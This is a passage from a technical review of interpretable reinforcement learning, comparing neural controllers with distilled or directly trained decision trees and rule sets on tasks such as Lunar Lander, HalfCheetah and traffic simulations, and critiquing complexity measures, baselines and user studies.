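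In the bachelor's thesis *Imitation learning from neural networks with continuous action spaces using regression trees*, Cichocki used DAgger to copy TD3-trained networks into regression trees. Trees with 12 leaves matched the network on Inverted Pendulum and Swimmer. On Hopper, the network scored 3,766, while trees with fewer than 50 leaves scored under 1,000 and trees with a thousand leaves reached about 3,000.

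More rounds of DAgger didn't always produce a better tree. On Inverted Pendulum, with episodes extended to 10,000 steps, one tree earned a perfect score, and a very similar tree a few rounds later scored 597. Cichocki explains that a successful tree never lets the pole come close to falling, so its runs add no examples of recovery. If 500 of the first 5,000 recorded states are near-falls, they make up 10% of the data, but after ten more rounds of 5,000 safe states they make up less than 1%. Ordinary tree fitting counts every state equally, so it may ignore the near-falls. Cichocki warns that an expert reviewing such a tree could easily approve a dangerous policy because it looks so much like a good one.

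VIPER, the distillation method that Vos and Verwer compared with DTPO, addresses this by weighting mistakes by how much they reduce return. It estimates this loss from the teacher's action values, subtracting the value of the student's action from that of the best action. DDPG's critic could supply a similar weight, Q(s, μ(s)) − Q(s, a), where a is the tree's action. A wrong push would then count heavily when the pole is about to fall and hardly at all when it is upright, provided the critic is accurate in states the teacher rarely visited.

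### ORCAID: rules from DDPG networks

Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, extracted rules from networks that DDPG had trained on nine tasks, from Mountain Car to HalfCheetah. Each rule pairs a region of states with a linear formula for each action. The regions come from an oblique tree, whose tests compare a weighted sum of several state values with a threshold. A single test such as "angle + 0.1 × angular velocity is above 0.02" can replace the many single-value tests needed to approximate the same boundary.

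The method clusters the states the network visits and samples new states around the cluster centres, so that common situations don't dominate the data. It then records the network's action in each sampled state. To find a test that divides the states, it tries boundaries through randomly chosen states and fits linear formulas on both sides. It keeps the boundary with the smallest squared error and, if that error is too large, refines the boundary with an evolutionary search. It then drops inputs that barely affect the fit and merges neighbouring regions that can share a formula. A DAgger loop repeats the process with states in which the rules and the network disagree.

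For Mountain Car, this left two rules, which performed as well as the network:

- In one region, acceleration = 0.8 × (position) + 0.4.
- Everywhere else, acceleration = 0.6 × (position) − 0.5 × (velocity) − 0.9.

ORCAID scales its inputs to between 0 and 1. On that scale the first formula is always positive and the second always negative, so a reader can see that the car accelerates right in one region and left in the other. The boundary between the regions is harder to read because it combines three oblique tests.

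Lopez-Miguel and colleagues trained three networks per task and fitted each surrogate three times. They compared ORCAID with ordinary trees and two established rule learners, Cubist and RuleFit, all combined with DAgger. ORCAID's rules generally had the lowest squared error and earned at least as much return as the others. Cubist came closest, and did slightly but not significantly better on HalfCheetah. Its models were always larger than ORCAID's. Ordinary trees and RuleFit sometimes earned less than 75% of the network's return. A lower error didn't always mean a higher return. On Inverted Double Pendulum, where the actor has to balance two linked poles, even small deviations could make them fall.

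The rules also helped find weaknesses in the networks. Many control tasks are symmetrical, so a good response to a pole leaning right should also work, mirrored, for a pole leaning left. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mirrored some of the extracted rules and let them override the network in the mirrored region. If the return rose, the network had been performing poorly there. The return rose in 38% of trials on Inverted Double Pendulum, 61% on Swimmer and 14% on HalfCheetah, with best gains of 5.0%, 4.2% and 2.9%. They tried 50 random changes for each of four ways of mirroring, so the best gains may be partly luck. Still, this use of a surrogate doesn't depend on perfect fidelity, because each change is tested in simulation.

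The evidence that people can read the rules is weaker. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measured model size and had six language models answer 15 questions about each surrogate. The answers favored ORCAID over ordinary trees on seven of the nine tasks and were evenly split on the other two. They were based on written explanations, and whether human readers would agree remains untested.

### A copied tree that keeps the pole swinging

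*Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* used noise instead of DAgger to reach unfamiliar states. Al-Tamari and Kadour randomly disturbed the actions of a TD3-trained network on Inverted Pendulum to push the pole close to falling, and recorded how the network recovered. They then fitted a tree with at most seven tests per decision. The tree matched the network's perfect score, keeping the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes.

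Although the network and the tree score equally, the network holds the pole almost still, while the tree's on-off pushes keep it swinging in a repeating pattern called a limit cycle. On a real machine, the constant switching could wear out the motor. Al-Tamari and Kadour suggest smoothing the tree's output with a filter, though this also delays the response.

The paper states that the tests prove the swing stays bounded, but 50 successful episodes are evidence, not proof. The reported swing of about 0.5 radians either way is also wrong or mislabelled, because an episode ends when the tilt exceeds about 0.2 radians.

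To keep the tree small, Al-Tamari and Kadour gave it an extra input they call "pole urgency", which is the angle plus a constant times the angular velocity. This input is almost a controller by itself. The CartPole law in the previous section, which earned the maximum return on a similar task, is 17.17 times the urgency with the constant set to 0.07.

### Pruning a copied tree

Distilled trees tend to grow as large as the designer allows. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic distilled networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves and then pruned them. They took the distillation step from *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and based their tests on *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), a larger comparison of distilled policies.

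Even before pruning, the results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Teacher's algorithm | Network | Tree, up to 1,024 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | TD3 | 355 | 355 |
| Mountain Car, continuous | SAC | 94 | 94 |
| Lunar Lander, continuous | SAC | 262 | 236 |
| Walker2d | SAC | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| HalfCheetah | SAC | 8,898 | 5,023 |

The most successful pruning method counts how often the controller passes through each branching point and removes the least-used ones in batches. After removing each batch, it runs the tree again and keeps the change only if the return stays above a threshold. If a batch fails, the method splits it in half and tests each half separately. These tests are needed because a rarely used branch may prevent a crash.

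On the continuous lander, the distilled tree scored 236.5 with 1,024 leaves, 163.5 with 126 and 206.4 with 32. Tree size alone almost certainly doesn't explain this fall and rise, since the reported spread was ±91 to ±164 points. Choosing the 32-leaf tree because it passed 200 therefore risks choosing a lucky result. Paleja's directly trained trees scored higher with only eight leaves and two state values per formula, so much of the distilled tree's size probably comes from its constant outputs.

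Ringer and Tokic record every accepted cut and its effect on return, so an auditor can trace how the final tree came about. They measure readability only by counting leaves.

### Distilled trees against directly trained trees

Paleja and colleagues compared distillation with direct training on six tasks, including Figure-8, in which a controller smooths traffic on a track that crosses itself. For distillation, they trained large networks with SAC and fitted trees to them, either from recorded actions alone or with DAgger. They also trained ICCTs directly with SAC.

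| Task | Tree from recorded actions | DAgger tree | ICCT, constant leaves | ICCT, two values per formula | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 155.0 | 776.6 | 984.0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lunar Lander | −285.5 | 184.7 | 192.4 | 258.4 | 298.5 |
| Lane Keeping | −359.0 | 395.2 | 374.2 | 458.5 | 478.2 |
| Single-lane ring | 123.2 | 121.5 | 120.5 | 121.9 | 121.7 |
| Multi-lane ring | 503.2 | 1,249.4 | 1,271.7 | 1,280.4 | 1,011.9 |
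| Figure-8 | 831.1 | 1,113.8 | 1,003.8 | 1,088.6 | 1,104.3 |

Trees fitted to recorded actions failed badly on most tasks, although they had 256 leaves on every task except the single-lane ring. The DAgger trees had only 16 to 32 leaves. Training on the right states therefore mattered far more than tree size. The single-lane ring results are not very informative, because all five controllers scored within three points of each other.

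On Figure-8, the DAgger tree had a higher average than every directly trained tree and the large network. Its lead over the network was within the margin of error, and its lead over the best ICCT was only slightly larger than the uncertainty. On Lunar Lander, the DAgger tree scored close to the ICCT with constant leaves and below every version with linear leaves, though only about five points below the version with one value per formula.

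On the multi-lane ring, the DAgger trees may also all have copied one of the better networks, which would make the comparison with the networks' average too favourable to the trees. The five networks averaged 1,011.9 with a standard error of 141, while the trees averaged 1,249.4 with a standard error of 3. If each tree had copied a different network, the trees' scores should have varied much more.

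All the distilled trees had constant leaves, so the comparison doesn't show whether direct training is better than distillation. The ICCTs had their clearest advantages with linear leaves. Comparing them with a DAgger tree that also has linear leaves, similar to ORCAID's but with single-value tests, would show how much of the advantage comes from the formulas in the leaves and how much from direct training.

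### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that designers should use readable models for decisions that seriously affect people, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Rudin's main premise is that an explanation can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would compute the same thing as the original model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are.

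The problem gets worse over a sequence of actions. If a surrogate is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it predicts ten actions in a row correctly only about 35% of the time.

An explanation can also match a model's output for the wrong reason. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and said that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that it may instead depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. Similarly, an attribution can credit a decision to the lander's height when it depended on velocity.

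Rudin adds that an opaque model with an explanation gives engineers two models to troubleshoot. After a crash, they would have to find out whether the network was wrong, the surrogate was wrong, or both.

Rudin also rejects the idea that readable models are necessarily less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and understanding the results and correcting the data brought larger gains. Rudin's examples involve prediction, though, whereas a controller's errors also change the states that follow. The results on HalfCheetah and Hopper suggest that using a small readable model for control can reduce performance by much more than 1%.

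Explanations can be useful even if they are never perfect. If an engineer could show that a surrogate's thrust is within 0.05 of the network's in every state, the engineer could use the surrogate to draw conclusions about the network. An average agreement such as 81.5% gives no such guarantee, because the mismatches could all fall in the most dangerous states.

Paleja and colleagues also object that a distilled tree only approximates its teacher, but this doesn't matter once the tree has replaced the teacher.

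### Why train a network first

Networks are usually easier to train than readable actors. Li and colleagues argue that searching directly for a readable policy usually requires expert knowledge to start well, and often works only on small problems. On Pendulum, Kaptein's directly trained tree needed far more steps than a neural actor. Akrour's robots also needed more prototypes to learn a gait than to perform it. Training a network first lets the designer use an efficient algorithm and choose the readable form later.

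This is a good reason to use a network for exploration, but not to leave it in control. Rudin makes the same distinction, accepting opaque models as a way to find out what performance is possible.

Distillation can also work poorly because the teacher may have learned a strategy that a small tree can't express. A network might keep a hopping robot upright with continual fine adjustments at the ankle, which a tree with constant leaves would copy badly. A tree trained directly might find a cruder gait that suits it better. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by extracting the rules first, then continuing to train them in the environment. DDPG's critic could be used to adjust the linear formulas directly, but the tests that choose between them would still need one of the methods for hard decisions.

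### Behaviour that shows only over time

Understanding each action of a walking robot doesn't necessarily show how the actions make up a stride. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) looked for this longer pattern in a TD3-trained network that scored 9,668 on HalfCheetah. They grouped 5,000 visited states by similarity and chose the number of groups that made the next group most predictable. The resulting ten groups correspond to phases of the stride, such as flying through the air, landing on the front leg and pulling in the rear leg.

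The phases form two cycles. In the shorter one, the robot goes through phases 0 to 5 and starts again. In the longer one, it leans further back in the air after phase 5, lands on its rear leg or both legs, and passes through four more phases before returning to phase 0. From phase 5, the robot went straight to phase 0 in 276 of 546 cases and to phase 6 in 244.

To find out what separates the two cases, Yasui and colleagues fitted a separate additive surrogate for each phase, a model that sums one curve per state value. The body's pitching speed influenced the joints much more in phase 5 when the longer cycle followed. Averaging over the whole run would have diluted this influence, because pitching speed matters much less in the other phases. The finding is a correlation, and testing whether it is causal would require changing the pitching speed in phase 5 to see whether the robot switches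 cycles.

The surrogates' fidelity also varied by phase, and was lowest in phase 1, when the front leg hits the ground and the forces change fastest. They accounted for only 61% of the variation in the network's actions in that phase, compared with 90% in phase 5. Yasui and colleagues argue that a surrogate can show which inputs matter without reproducing the exact torques, but Rudin warns about this kind of explanation.

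The method at first failed to find consistent phases on Ant and Walker2D. In *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026) traced this to two faults. First, similar postures can lead to different movements, so the revised method groups data by the state, action, next state and next action combined. Second, the original score favored groups that were too broad, because a robot that stays in the same group for many steps is easy to predict. The new score multiplies the chance of leaving a phase by the chance of moving to its most common successor.

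On this score, transitions were most regular on HalfCheetah, at 0.846, followed by Ant at 0.462 and Walker2D at 0.023. But the new score penalises slow movements. If every phase lasted seven steps and always led to the same next phase, the score would be 1/7 × 1/7, or about 0.02. Walker2D's phases last several steps, so its low score doesn't show that its stride is irregular.

Gait phases are a reason to study behaviour over time, but they don't justify choosing a network over a readable actor. They come from recorded movement, which depends on the robot's body and the ground as well as on the controller. The same analysis would work on a readable actor, and a reader may need it just as much. In the HyperCombinator, the cheetah's linear sub-policies also repeated in time with its stride, a pattern that appeared only when the robot ran.

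## What readability costs in return

An engineer with several candidate actors for the lander can plot each one's average return against its complexity. If one actor is simpler than a second and has a higher return, the engineer can discard the second. The actors that remain form the *Pareto frontier*, along which a higher return always comes with more complexity. The return lost to readability is the gap between the best actor of any kind and the best one that a person can still follow. The size of this gap therefore depends on how the engineer measures complexity.

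### The lander's frontier

Paleja and colleagues drew this frontier for ICCTs on Lunar Lander, using SAC and five training runs per design. They kept the tree at eight leaves and varied the number of state values that each formula in a leaf could use. They also trained a tree with constant leaves and three sizes of network:

| Actor | Parameters | Average return | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
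| Tree, 1 state value per formula | 69 | 190.1 | 13.7 |
| Tree, 2 state values | 101 | 258.4 | 7.0 |
| Tree, 3 state values | 133 | 275.8 | 1.5 |
| Tree, all 8 state values | 165 | 300.5 | 1.2 |
| Tree, 32 constant leaves | 157 | 192.4 | 10.7 |
| Small network | 110 | 231.6 | 49.8 |
| Medium network | 222 | 288.7 | 2.8 |
| Large network | 68,610 | 298.5 | 0.7 |

The four trees with linear formulas form the frontier. The tree with constant leaves falls below it because the tree with two values per formula has fewer parameters and scores 66 points more. All three networks also fall below it. The tree with full formulas matches the large network, so using a tree does not lower the score on this task. Limiting each formula to two values lowers the score by about 40 points, but it stays well above the 200 points needed to solve the task.

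The return rises quickly at first and then slowly. The second value per formula adds 68 points, the third adds 17, and the remaining five add 25 between them. *BASIL* (2025), a method that evolves rule-based policies, uses a score that makes such choices automatically:

fitness = average return − λ × complexity,

where complexity is the total number of conditions in all the rules and λ is the return that the designer would give up to remove one condition. The same score can rank the lander trees if complexity means the number of weights in their formulas. Eight leaves with two engine formulas each have 16, 32, 48 or 128 weights. With λ = 2, the scores are 158, 194, 180 and 45, so the tree with two values per formula wins. With λ = 1, three values win, and below about 0.3 the full formulas do. The designer still has to choose λ, and the task gives no guidance on that.

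Adding leaves to the tree improves return less than adding values to the formulas. Paleja and colleagues also kept the formulas at two values and varied the tree from two leaves to 32, which raised the parameter count from 23 to 413 but improved return only slightly. This agrees with the SPLIT-PO results, in which lander controllers with a single leaf solved the task.

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic cut leaves from distilled trees. On most tasks, the return declined gradually, then fell sharply once the tree became too small. On Acrobot, in which a two-link arm must swing its tip above a line, some cuts temporarily raised the return. They suggest that the removed branches had overfitted the training data.

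### Where the measures disagree

Several of Paleja's actors reach the maximum return on Inverted Pendulum, so they differ only in complexity:

| Actor | State values per formula | Parameters | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 32 leaves | 0 | 125 | 984 |
| Tree, 8 leaves | 1 | 45 | 1,000 |
| Tree, 4 leaves | 2 | 29 | 1,000 |
| Tree, 2 leaves | 3 | 17 | 1,000 |
| Tree, 2 leaves | all 4 | 13 | 1,000 |
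| Network, two hidden layers of 6 units | | 79 | 1,000 |

The tree with full formulas has the fewest parameters of any actor in the table. It is also the most complex tree by the measure Paleja and colleagues use to rank theirs, the number of values per formula. Neither measure shows whether a person would rather read one test and two formulas with four terms each, or seven tests and eight formulas with one term each.

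The network has fewer parameters than the tree with constant leaves, but that doesn't make it more readable. Computing one push takes 66 multiplications, which a person could do by hand in under six minutes at five seconds each. But each hidden unit in the first layer mixes all four state values, and each one in the second layer mixes all six outputs of the first, so the person would get the right number without learning a rule such as "push harder when the pole falls faster".

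Parameter counts also depend on the counting rules. Paleja and colleagues count three numbers per test in an ICCT but two in a distilled tree, so on the lander, an ICCT with 32 constant leaves has 157 parameters and a distilled tree of the same shape has 126. For sparse formulas, they count two numbers per state value, presumably the weight and which input it multiplies. Full formulas need only the weights. Using all eight state values per formula instead of three therefore raises the lander tree's count by only 24%, although a reader has to interpret 128 weights instead of 48.

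Counting leaves ignores what the tests and leaves contain. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) uses SAC to train trees whose tests can combine several state values. On the lander, such a tree with eight leaves could have 63 weights and thresholds in its tests alone. An ICCT with the same number of leaves has seven tests, each comparing one named value with one threshold. Ringer and Tokic, who use leaf count as their measure, acknowledge that a larger tree with clearer attributes might be easier to read than a smaller one.

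Program length has a similar problem. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) trains short programs to schedule jobs and measures their complexity by depth, the number of nested choices. The paper argues that deeper programs make stronger policies, but caps the depth at four because people find large programs hard to understand. These programs grow in proportion to their depth, whereas a full decision tree doubles its leaves with every level. A program of depth four is therefore much smaller than a full decision tree of the same depth.

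### The claim of a 33% advantage

Paleja and colleagues report that ICCTs outperform networks by 33% on average on the multi-lane ring road, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters. The best sparse tree, with three values per formula and 269 parameters, scored 1,280.8. The networks scored as follows:

| Network | Units per hidden layer | Parameters | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | 221 | 646.4 |
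| Medium | 32 | 3,266 | 1,239.5 |
| Large | 256 | 83,458 | 1,011.9 |

The tree's return of 1,280.8 is about 3% higher than that of the medium network, which is the best of the three networks and the one an engineer would deploy. The tree's lead over the networks' average of 966 is 33%, but that average includes a network with only three hidden units for 66 inputs. The large network has about 310 times as many parameters as the tree, but the medium one has only 12 times as many.

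The 3% lead is probably real, since it is several times larger than the standard errors of 7.7 and 4.2. It would be an impressive result even without the larger claim, because a person can read the tree and it still slightly outperforms the best network. Comparing the best tree with at most three values per formula to the best network on every task gives a more balanced picture:

| Task | Best sparse tree | Best network | Difference |
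|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 275.8 | 298.5 | −7.6% |
| Lane Keeping | 458.5 | 478.2 | −4.1% |
| Single-lane ring | 121.9 | 121.8 | +0.1% |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,280.8 | 1,239.5 | +3.3% |
| Figure-8 | 1,088.6 | 1,104.3 | −1.4% |

Making the actor readable reduces return only slightly on all six tasks. In the home battery study, which used DDPG with five charging settings, the shallowest tree's daily cost was only about 4% higher than the network's.

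A small difference in return can still hide an important difference in behaviour. In a simulated stretch of the I-94 motorway in Michigan, the car had to merge from a ramp and leave by a later exit. Paleja and colleagues counted unsafe events over ten test episodes:

| Actor | Parameters | Return | Unsafe lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 2 leaves, 1 value per formula | 15 | 878.7 | 14 |
| Tree, 2 leaves, 2 values | 23 | 899.7 | 7 |
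| Tree, 4 leaves, 1 value | 33 | 858.6 | 30 |
| Tree, 4 leaves, 2 values | 49 | 910.9 | 0 |
| Tree, 8 leaves, 1 value | 69 | 871.8 | 9 |
| Small network | 46 | 907.1 | 13 |
| Medium network | 862 | 901.3 | 0 |
| Large network | 71,426 | 897.1 | 3 |

Among the trees with four leaves, the one with a single value per formula made 30 unsafe lane changes, while the one with two made none, although its return was only 6% lower. Only the large network braked hard enough to count as a collision, and it did so once. Each result is a single figure with no spread across training runs, so the exact ranking may be partly luck. The results still show why an engineer choosing a point on the frontier should plot safety violations as well as return.

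### Comparing kinds of policy without human readers

Trees, formulas and networks have different parts, so counting leaves or weights doesn't give a common measure. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) translated all of them into the same kind of program, then measured the time each program took to compute one action and its size in bytes. The time stands for the effort of working out a single action by hand, and the size for the effort of reading the whole policy.

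The translation step, which they call unfolding, writes out every calculation in plain Python, one after another. For Mountain Car with three discrete actions, one linear policy becomes three lines like

y₀ = 0.969 × (position) − 30.830 × (velocity) + 0.575,

followed by comparisons that pick the action with the largest result. Unfolding matters because numerical software normally performs such sums in a single optimised operation, which can hide how many there are. Without it, policies of the same kind but very different sizes got almost identical measurements.

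Kohler and colleagues took trained networks from a public collection and used imitation learning, including DAgger, to distil them into 15 types of policy: linear policies, trees and oblique trees of five sizes each, and four sizes of small network. The original networks had been trained with PPO or DQN on eight simple control tasks, SAC on four MuJoCo tasks and DQN on four Atari games. For the Atari games, the policies received the positions of objects instead of pixels. The distillation produced about 40,000 policies. For each task, the researchers kept the best policy of each type and retested it on 100 new episodes, to guard against choosing one that was lucky the first time.

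The policies ranked differently by speed and by program size. Trees were faster than networks because a tree follows only one path to choose each action. But a network could have a smaller program than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

The results also varied by task, and no type of policy was best on all of them. On the simple control tasks, the distilled policies almost always matched their teachers, and small networks did so most often. On the Atari games, trees did best. On the MuJoCo tasks, the distilled policies fell short of their teachers on average. A small network offered the best trade-off on both measures for the lander with discrete actions, and a tree did for Pong.

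Simpler policies didn't always get lower returns. On the lander, return held up until policies became too simple. Only policies below a certain complexity solved Pong. Kohler and colleagues suggest that limiting complexity can help a policy generalise, and Ringer and Tokic suggest much the same about pruning.

The lander result has the same weakness as the 79-parameter network for the pendulum. Time and bytes measure how much there is to compute or read, but not whether an intermediate result means anything. A network can beat other policies on both measures and still contain hidden units that nobody can describe. Kohler and colleagues present the measures as stand-ins for simulatability, and they work well for that narrower purpose.

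### What makes readability expensive

The number of joints matters because each constant leaf sets the torque at every joint at once. A gait that needed every combination of four torque levels at six joints would require 4⁶ = 4,096 leaves, while one with two joints would require only 16. Real gaits use far fewer combinations, but the number of leaves needed still grows with the number of joints. Ringer and Tokic's distilled trees matched the network on Swimmer, which has two joints, but kept only about half of its return on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which have six each. Ringer and Tokic think the limit of 1,024 leaves probably caused the drop.

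The number of joints doesn't fully explain how much performance a readable actor loses. HalfCheetah and Walker2d have the same number of joints and the same number of state values, yet SMOSE, with its linear experts, nearly matched the large SAC network on Walker2d and fell far short of it on HalfCheetah. The loss also depends on how much a network can gain from fine adjustments. On HalfCheetah, larger networks keep producing faster gaits.

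A full formula gets long when there are many inputs. On the multi-lane ring, the 16-leaf tree with full formulas has 2,189 parameters, because each of its 32 formulas has a weight for each of the 66 inputs. But the tree with only two inputs per formula scored higher, 1,280.4 against 1,248.6. Most of the 22 vehicles' positions and speeds were apparently unnecessary, and leaving them out helped. Many inputs are a problem for a readable actor mainly when a good policy needs many of them at once.

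Kohler and colleagues found more evidence that inputs matter. Some fairly simple policies solved Pong, which has 20 state values, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. They also trained a statistical model to predict the complexity of the distilled policies from the properties of each task. The number of state values accounted for 81% of the model's predictive power for computing time and 36% for program size, while the number of actions accounted for about 2% or less of either. Part of this result was inevitable, because a linear policy with more inputs always takes longer to compute. The result is also about the policies' complexity, not how much return they lost. Only four of the 16 tasks used MuJoCo robots, which is too few to rule out an effect of joints.

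### Named features from images

A readable actor that works from a camera needs software that turns the pixels into named quantities, such as the position of the nearest car. Developing this software takes work for every new task. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces iTRACE, which uses vision-language models (AI models that interpret both images and text) to do this work.

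In Skiing, an Atari game in which a skier must pass through gates, iTRACE first shows a version of GPT-4o example images and asks which features matter for the decision. The answers include the positions of the next gate's poles, the nearest tree and the skier, and the skier's horizontal speed. The researchers ask 50 times and keep the most common answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then writes code to calculate these features from images that a separate program has divided into objects. The researchers also generate 50 versions of this code, discard those that crash or always give the same output, and choose the largest group of versions that agree.

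The resulting code is about 20,000 times too slow for reinforcement learning. The researchers therefore use it to label 10,000 images, train a small image network on 7,000 of them to reproduce the labels, and keep the rest for validation and testing. They then use PPO to train a tree, adapted from the ICCT, to choose actions from the network's outputs.

The paper tests the method on a grid world in which an agent looks for a red ball, a motorway simulation with high-level decisions about lanes and speed, and Skiing. On all three, the tree outperformed a neural policy given the same named features and came close to one trained directly on images, so relying on named features reduced performance only slightly on these tasks. The paper also tests whether the language models can write decision trees themselves, and concludes that they could not produce valid policies without the reinforcement-learning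 step.

A reader can follow the tree but not the image network that supplies its inputs. Suppose the tree tests whether the next gate is to the left of the skier. If the image network misplaces the gate, the tree will steer the skier the wrong way, and nothing in the tree will show why. An engineer can at least compare a named feature with the image, which isn't possible for the features inside a prototype wrapper such as PW-Net.

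The reported accuracy overstates how reliable the features are. The researchers compared the image network's output with the generated code's output, not with the true positions, so the network is scored as correct when it reproduces the code's mistakes. The model had labelled decorations as part of the skier in some of the example images it was shown. Even measured against the code, one of the motorway features had a mean squared error of 1.153, while most continuous features had errors below 0.005. The researchers didn't test whether people could understand the trees. Both language models date from 2024, so current ones may well label images more accurately.

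### Weak baselines, few runs and unequal tuning

A readable actor can seem to lose no return because the network it is compared with is poor. *ReShap* (2026), which fits readable surrogates to networks with discrete actions, reports a surrogate that earned 198.4% of a DQN network's return on the lander. The best controllers in the earlier lander table score about 300, so this network probably scored no more than about 150. A decision tree matched the network's action in 78.0% of states, compared with 73.0% for the surrogate, but earned only 45.6% of the network's return. On two Atari games, a network trained with A2C took the same action throughout, so every surrogate matched it perfectly.

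Ringer and Tokic found a similar case on the lander with discrete actions, where a PPO network scored 149 and the tree copied from it scored 233. They suggest that the network overfitted and the tree generalised better. Whatever the reason, comparing a tree with a teacher that fails to solve the task is a poor way to measure how much readability lowers return.

Thresholds for success can be equally arbitrary, because some tasks have no official threshold and researchers choose their own. Ringer and Tokic used 1,500 for Walker2d and −200 for Pendulum, while Kohler and colleagues used 2,000 and −400. Ringer and Tokic's distilled trees scored 1,815 and −207, so each tree passes one threshold and fails the other. Kohler and colleagues also counted HalfCheetah as solved at 3,000, about a third of what Ringer and Tokic's SAC network scored.

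With only five training runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 standard errors either side of the mean. For the lander tree with one value per formula, the interval is 152 to 228, so the tree may or may not solve the task on average. For the small network, it is 93 to 370, which is too wide to rank the network against any of the sparse trees. The full tree's two-point lead over the large network is also within this margin of uncertainty.

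Unequal tuning is harder to detect because papers seldom report how many settings the researchers tried. The appendix to Paleja and colleagues' earlier paper lists the final settings for each method. On Figure-8, the trees with one, two, three and all values per formula used learning rates of 0.0006, 0.0006, 0.0007 and 0.00055, while all three networks used 0.0005. This suggests that the researchers tuned the trees more individually, although the large network still scored higher than any of them. The networks also used 0.0005 on the multi-lane ring, but 0.0003 on most other tasks. The large network's runs on the ring varied widely, so a lower rate might have made its training more stable. Trying the same number of settings for every method would show how much of the tree's advantage over the large network comes from tuning.

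## Whether people can predict, verify and correct a readable actor

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* reports that its measures of computing time and program size lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies. Such measures are only as informative as the user studies that support them, and *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* acknowledges that counting leaves can't replace controlled tests with people.

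### Working out the action by hand

Paleja and colleagues tested their trees, the ICCTs, in an online survey of 34 people. Participants saw a driving controller with all its parameters and a list of input values, and had to calculate its output. Each person did this for a tree, a neural network and a text version of a tree, in which each leaf became a short paragraph stating its conditions and formulas. Each controller came with three sets of inputs, and every answer had two parts, an acceleration and a lane change, so the highest possible score for each controller was six.

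On the I-94 motorway task, people calculated the tree's outputs more accurately than the network's (p < .05). They also worked faster with the tree and rated it more interpretable on a 13-item questionnaire (p < .001 for both). The text version did about as well as the tree on all three measures. Results on the multi-lane ring road were similar.

People didn't improve with practice. They were fastest and most accurate on the first set of inputs, perhaps because they got tired later or because the first questions involved fewer cars. Some participants also saw a picture of the traffic, but it gave no significant benefit, and their accuracy and ratings were slightly lower.

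Each participant saw only one of the two roads, so the I-94 results come from fewer than 34 people. The network was presumably small, since nobody could work through tens of thousands of parameters in a survey. The study therefore supports the narrow claim that people can calculate a small tree's action more easily than a network's.

### Following a rule without understanding it

Hand calculation tests what Lipton calls simulatability. A person can multiply a distance by 0.3 and subtract 4 without knowing what the inputs mean or realising that the result makes a car brake. This may be why the traffic picture didn't help.

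*ReShap* shows that people can work out an agent's action without understanding it. Its 50 participants traced a decision tree for the video game Ms. Pac-Man, using 16 unnamed numbers that an image network had extracted from the screen. On one path in the printed tree, the agent takes action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. A person can follow this path without learning whether the agent is chasing a pellet or fleeing a ghost. The paper acknowledges that the features lack clear meanings. The survey questions also give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, so they don't fit the printed tree, which tests feature 13 first.

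The best format also depends on the reader. In the user study in *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), people predicted an agent's actions better from a tree than from text. The advantage was about half a correct answer, weighted by confidence. But participants preferred the text, and those with little computing experience predicted better from a modified version of the text than from the tree.

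*Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023) found a similar mismatch in a self-driving simulator, where people preferred kinds of explanation that were less useful for the task. High ratings are therefore weak evidence of understanding. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated tree programs for the game Pong above three other kinds of readable policy, but the ratings don't show that the practitioners could predict what the programs would do.

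### Bounding an action with boxes

An engineer can check a tree over a range of states without testing each one. Paleja and colleagues give the example of checking that a car never accelerates above a set limit when a person is within five metres.

Suppose a car follows another using this rule, with the gap in metres and the acceleration in metres per second squared:

- If gap < 10, acceleration = 0.3 × gap − 4.
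- Otherwise, acceleration = 0.5.

For gaps from 0 to 5, only the first formula applies. Its value rises steadily from −4 at gap 0 to −2.5 at gap 5, so calculating these two values is enough to prove that the car brakes at every gap in the range. The range from 8 to 12 includes the threshold, so both formulas apply. The acceleration rises from −1.6 to −1 up to the threshold, then jumps to 0.5.

With several inputs, each leaf covers a box made up of one interval for each input. The box at the top of the tree has no limits, and each test on the way down narrows one interval. To find a formula's highest value in a box, the engineer uses the top of the interval for inputs with positive weights and the bottom for those with negative weights. If the braking formula also subtracts 0.2 times the closing speed, and that speed ranges from 0 to 10 metres per second, the acceleration for gaps from 0 to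 5 lies between −6 and −2.5.

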